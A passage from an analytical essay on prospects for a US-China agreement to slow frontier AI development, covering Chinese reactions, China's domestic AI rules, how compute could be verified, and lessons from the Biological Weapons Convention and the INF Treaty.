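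China's practical aims are access to technology and a say in the rules. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

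Chinese experts have been blunter. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, collects their reactions to Amodei's September essay. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American officials reject a moratorium to preserve US technological dominance, while American companies call for a slowdown to stop competitors from catching up. On this view, both camps want to contain China and differ only in method. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead.

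The charge is partly right, since both Amodei and House Speaker Mike Johnson want the United States to stay ahead. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, and Johnson rejects a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China". But they disagree about what American companies should do, and Amodei's proposal would slow those companies first. Ma predicted that no company would slow down. A week later, Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

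If Beijing suspects that a slowdown is a trick to keep it behind, that suspicion can block an agreement even if it is mistaken. Beijing will want something valuable first, probably chips, which are what Amodei least wants to give up. The two sides also disagree about who is winning, and a country that believes it is about to catch up has little reason to accept a freeze. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, while Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot".

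### What China limits at home

China already restricts its AI developers, in some ways more than the United States does. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites rules that protect children, limits on deepfakes and a court ruling that companies may not dismiss workers to replace them with AI. Since August 2023, companies have also had to register most public chatbots with regulators and pass a security assessment. They prepare the thousands of test questions the USCC described for this assessment.

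These rules apply to products. The 2023 regulation exempts models that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally to build the next one. None of the rules caps training runs or the automation of research, both of which Amodei wants to limit.

The rules do show that the Communist Party will impose costs on its own companies when it feels threatened. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens party rule and called for more control. A party that worries about chatbots spreading dissent should worry more about a system that nobody can control. But it could also conclude that it needs its own powerful AI as soon as possible, to watch for dissent and match the Americans.

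### Whether a joint slowdown is possible

Hyams, a former technology executive on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, thinks Chinese companies would probably slow down if American ones did. He says they own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by distilling American models. Amodei described a more gradual route to the Security Council, starting with the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons from his first essay. Countries would next build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Each step would give them practice for harder agreements.

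Hyams has shown that China might be unable to keep up its speed, which is different from choosing restraint. If Chinese companies depend on copying, they would slow down only after copying what already exists, and the American lead would shrink until then. He also praises the United States for leading a "global collaboration" after the Soviets got the bomb in 1949, instead of racing, but it did both, and by 1967 it had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads. That history suggests that two rivals can cooperate on safety for decades while still racing.

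In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the two governments are caught in a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to develop AI. But both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through shared software and supply chains. The paper therefore argues that they can cooperate to contain such incidents without having to trust each other, share their best models or slow down. Disclosing incidents would be the difficult part, because a company that reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the consequences itself and may show attackers where it is vulnerable.

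This view fits what the two governments have done, and neither side gains much by cheating on a narrow agreement. Such agreements can still fail when the two sides need them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. More importantly for supporters of pacing, an incident channel gives safety researchers no extra time.

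Opponents of any limit reply that it would help whichever side cheats, and they expect that side to be China. Journalists and investors watch American laboratories, and some employees resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state programme would risk prison. An agreement that relied on good faith would therefore constrain the United States more. This is a good argument against limits that nobody can verify, but a weak one against talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The suspicion is mutual, since Ma says that American companies want others to slow down "while they keep running", and the United States has classified programmes of its own.

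### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model leaves physical traces because it takes many rare chips and a lot of electricity. An agreement could use these traces in several ways.

| What to check | How | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Record the output of the few factories that make them, then visit the owners and count | Smuggled chips, and chips that owners bought before the count began |
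| Data centres | Look for power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, and compare electricity use with what the owner declares | Small sites, and the purpose of the work inside large ones |
| Large training runs | Examine computer logs and the traffic between chips | Runs split between sites or disguised as work for customers |
| Research inside companies | Station inspectors there and let them interview staff | Laboratories that nobody has declared, and ideas that researchers carry in their heads |

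A cluster of 50,000 H100 chips uses about 70 megawatts, including cooling, more power than 50,000 American homes use. A satellite can spot a site like that, but it can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could partly distinguish the two by examining the network, since conventional training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can serve a customer. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it consists of running the model repeatedly.

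Inspectors inside companies, like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, would learn much more, but they would also see the training methods that companies most want to protect. Anthropic withheld evidence from the published version of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, and it would presumably show a Chinese inspector far less. Engineers would need tools that confirm how much and what kind of computing a site has done without revealing the model. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, though each side would first have to trust the AI.

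Inspectors would also have to find nearly all of a country's advanced chips. If a country had a million and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 50,000 could in about two months carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed.

Better algorithms make violations easier to hide. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After three years the same result would take one twenty-seventh of the computing, so about 1,850 chips could produce it in two months. Those chips would use under three megawatts, so a cheat could hide them in an ordinary industrial building. The inspectors would then have to account for 99.8 per cent of the country's chips.

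How much hidden chips matter depends on the purpose of the agreement. A cheater with 1,850 chips could rebuild an old model but not overtake rivals that legally use hundreds of thousands, because discovering new methods takes far more computing than repeating known ones. A limit on the pace of AI development, meant to stop either country from gaining a large lead, could therefore work despite some hidden chips, but a ban on a particular dangerous ability could not, because a cheater needs to reach that ability only once. In Amodei's plan, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the easiest step to sign but would be among the hardest to check, since a country could break it with an existing model and a few servers.

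### A treaty that failed and one that worked

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972 and in force since 1975, already bans biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme to develop them in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The convention has no system of inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

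The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. At its height the programme employed around 60,000 people at dozens of sites. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence.

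This is strong historical evidence for the argument from rivalry. The Soviet Union did not copy Nixon's restraint, and it broke its own promise on an enormous scale for well over a decade. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, despite their promise, which nobody could check.

AI resembles biology in that the same equipment and knowledge have peaceful and military uses, and a secret project can hide behind a civilian one. But a large AI project would be easier to find than a germ laboratory, which needs no rare chips and very little electricity. Being deceived about AI could also do more harm. The United States lost little from Soviet cheating because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the harm from a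 single successful deception could be irreversible.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went much better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while their counterparts lived outside a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans could X-ray containers leaving the factory to check which missile was inside.

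Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then, neither country had the right to send inspectors to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Chip factories are a similar bottleneck, and the X-ray machine is a good model for a device that checks what a data centre is doing without revealing its secrets. But missiles are easier to control in other ways. A banned missile is a violation wherever an inspector finds it, while a chip's legality depends on the program it runs. Unlike a missile, an AI model of a given capability also becomes 27 times easier to build in three years. The Soviet Union signed only after the United States had put its own new missiles in Europe, which supports the idea that Washington could use chip controls as a bargaining tool. But the negotiations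 took six years, from 1981 to 1987. At the 2026 rate of one new generation of models every four to six months, a frontier laboratory would release 12 to 18 generations in that time.
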